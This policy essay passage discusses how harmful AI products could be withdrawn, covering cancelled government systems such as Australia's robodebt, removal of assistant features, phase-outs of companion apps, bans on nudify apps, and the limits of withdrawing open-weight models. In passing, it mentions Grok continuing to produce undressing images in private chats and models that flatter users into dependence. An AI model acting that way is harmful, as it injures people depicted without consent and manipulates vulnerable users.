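Governments have cancelled many of their own AI and other automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Thirty-one were already in use, nine had been through a pilot, and three were in development. The other eighteen, mostly facial recognition systems, were banned pre-emptively.

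In 31 of the 61 cases, the agency doubted that the system worked. Criticism or protest from civil society played a part in 26, critical media coverage in 24 and legal action in 19 (a case could have several causes). A company withdrew the system in only three cases. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) used an incident database and a survey of practitioners to study why organisations of all kinds abandon AI systems. It found that the reasons often had little to do with ethics. A project may cost too much, lack good data or lose its sponsor in management.

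The people affected by these systems did not want them, unlike the users of a popular chatbot. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines abandonment as a decision "made from above", usually after calls from below. With GPT-4o and Doubao's characters, users called for the product to be kept. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly accused people of owing money. When the government stopped using it, the harm from new false debts stopped too, and the people the system had harmed did not seek a substitute elsewhere.

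Even so, robodebt ran for nearly four years, despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud also continued after its errors were well known. The people these systems hurt were mostly poor and had to prove their innocence, while the agencies expected to save money. So withdrawal can be slow even when hardly anyone enjoys the product, if the people who benefit from it also decide whether to withdraw it. The same could be true of an AI company whose heaviest users bring in the most money.

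The 61 cases are therefore weak evidence of whether a government could take a chatbot away from people who love it, but better evidence of how to get a decision made. Of the 31 systems already in use, 18 ended after a government review or a legal challenge, so it may help to give outsiders the access they need to check a system early.

### A feature of a large assistant

AI services meet the six conditions to very different degrees. The easiest thing to withdraw is one feature of a large general assistant, such as Doubao's characters or Grok's tool for undressing people in photographs. The best method is to remove only that feature. Only a few companies run such assistants, they cannot hide, and most of their users would barely notice the change.

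The withdrawal is most likely to fail if the feature survives under another name. A user who has lost a Doubao character can describe it in an ordinary chat and ask the assistant to play along, because the underlying model can still do it. The company would have to train the model to decline, or at least to stop encouraging dependence, and an independent party would have to test it. Grok's continued compliance in private chats shows why the tests should cover more than publicly visible output.

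Users may also move to a rival assistant that kept the feature. The Montreal Protocol addressed a similar problem by giving every producer in a country the same deadlines, so no company lost customers by obeying first. A rule with one date for all large assistants would do the same for AI companies. The rule should also specify which features they must remove, or cautious companies will remove language tutors as well as AI boyfriends.

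### A dedicated companion app

A companion app is harder to withdraw because the feature at issue is the whole product. For minors, the most promising measure is an age limit combined with safer ways to get support. If the evidence ever justified withdrawing a particular app for adults, it would be better to phase it out and let users export their data than to close it suddenly.

The CFC timetable is a reasonable model. The regulator could first stop the app from accepting new users. If 5% of the existing users chose to leave each month, 54% would remain after a year and 29% after two. The company could then limit hours of use, and finally close the app on a date announced at the start. Until then, users could download their conversations in one file, say goodbye, and get help if they wanted it.

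Users who can export their data can rebuild a companion in a safer app, but also in a worse one. Providing the export is probably still right, because people attached enough to want it will look for a replacement anyway. The easiest replacement to find therefore needs to be reasonably safe, which requires leaving some companions on the market, as Sri Lanka did with less toxic pesticides.

A phase-out is most likely to fail because users are attached to the service. Those who accept no substitute will use the notice period to find an offshore provider or to organise against the decision, as GPT-4o's users did. Open-weight models also make it cheap to start a new supplier. Minors may get around an age limit by passing as adults.

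### An image tool that harms non-users

A full ban makes the most sense for a "nudify" app, because the victims are people other than its users. Lawful users lose nothing, since ordinary photo editors do everything else they need. Nobody has a good claim to a notice period, so the ban doesn't need to be phased in, as it would for a companion app.

The nudify case lacks control over supply. Anyone can download the image model that a nudify site needs, so there is no equivalent of the methaqualone factory. The practical aim is to keep cutting these sites off from customers through the points of control. Operators can move, so this work would never end, much as Sri Lanka's regulators had to keep watching for the next pesticide.

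Persistent users are the other threat to such a ban. Suppose it made 95% of users give up, but the remaining 5% had been making 40% of the images. The ban would prevent at most 60% of the images. That would spare a great many people and be well worth doing, but victims would see much less improvement than someone counting website visits would. The police would still have to pursue the people who make the images.

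### An open-weight model

Once an open-weight model is public, it meets almost none of the conditions, because anyone with a copy can supply it to others. The copies also never run out, whereas people used up the remaining Quaaludes and the CFCs in old refrigerators eventually leaked away. Air samples taken in South Korea could reveal a Chinese factory that was breaking the CFC rules, but no instrument can detect a model running in someone's home.

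The most promising form of withdrawal is a phase-out for organisations, because they have auditors and something to lose if they don't comply. A government could require them to list the models in their products, set a date for removing the dangerous one and make sure that a legal alternative exists. Six months, DoorDash's upper estimate for replacing a deeply embedded model, might be a fair deadline for companies that already know which models they use. Smaller firms may need help paying for the change, as poorer countries did when phasing out CFCs. Anything more ambitious would fail because people could keep private copies, and enforcing a full ban in their homes would greatly reduce their privacy to little effect.

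A government has better options before publication. It can control the advanced chips needed for training, which are hard to copy and come from few companies. A developer can also release a model first to a small group of trusted users, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Both approaches need international cooperation, because the best open-weight models now come from China and an American rule would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing one.

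Kelly's argument is most persuasive here. If one developer holds a model back, another will probably publish something similar within months. Old models fall out of use as better ones appear, so a model that flatters its users into dependence may become rare without any ban. A model that is good at hacking will also fall out of use, but its replacement will probably be better at hacking.
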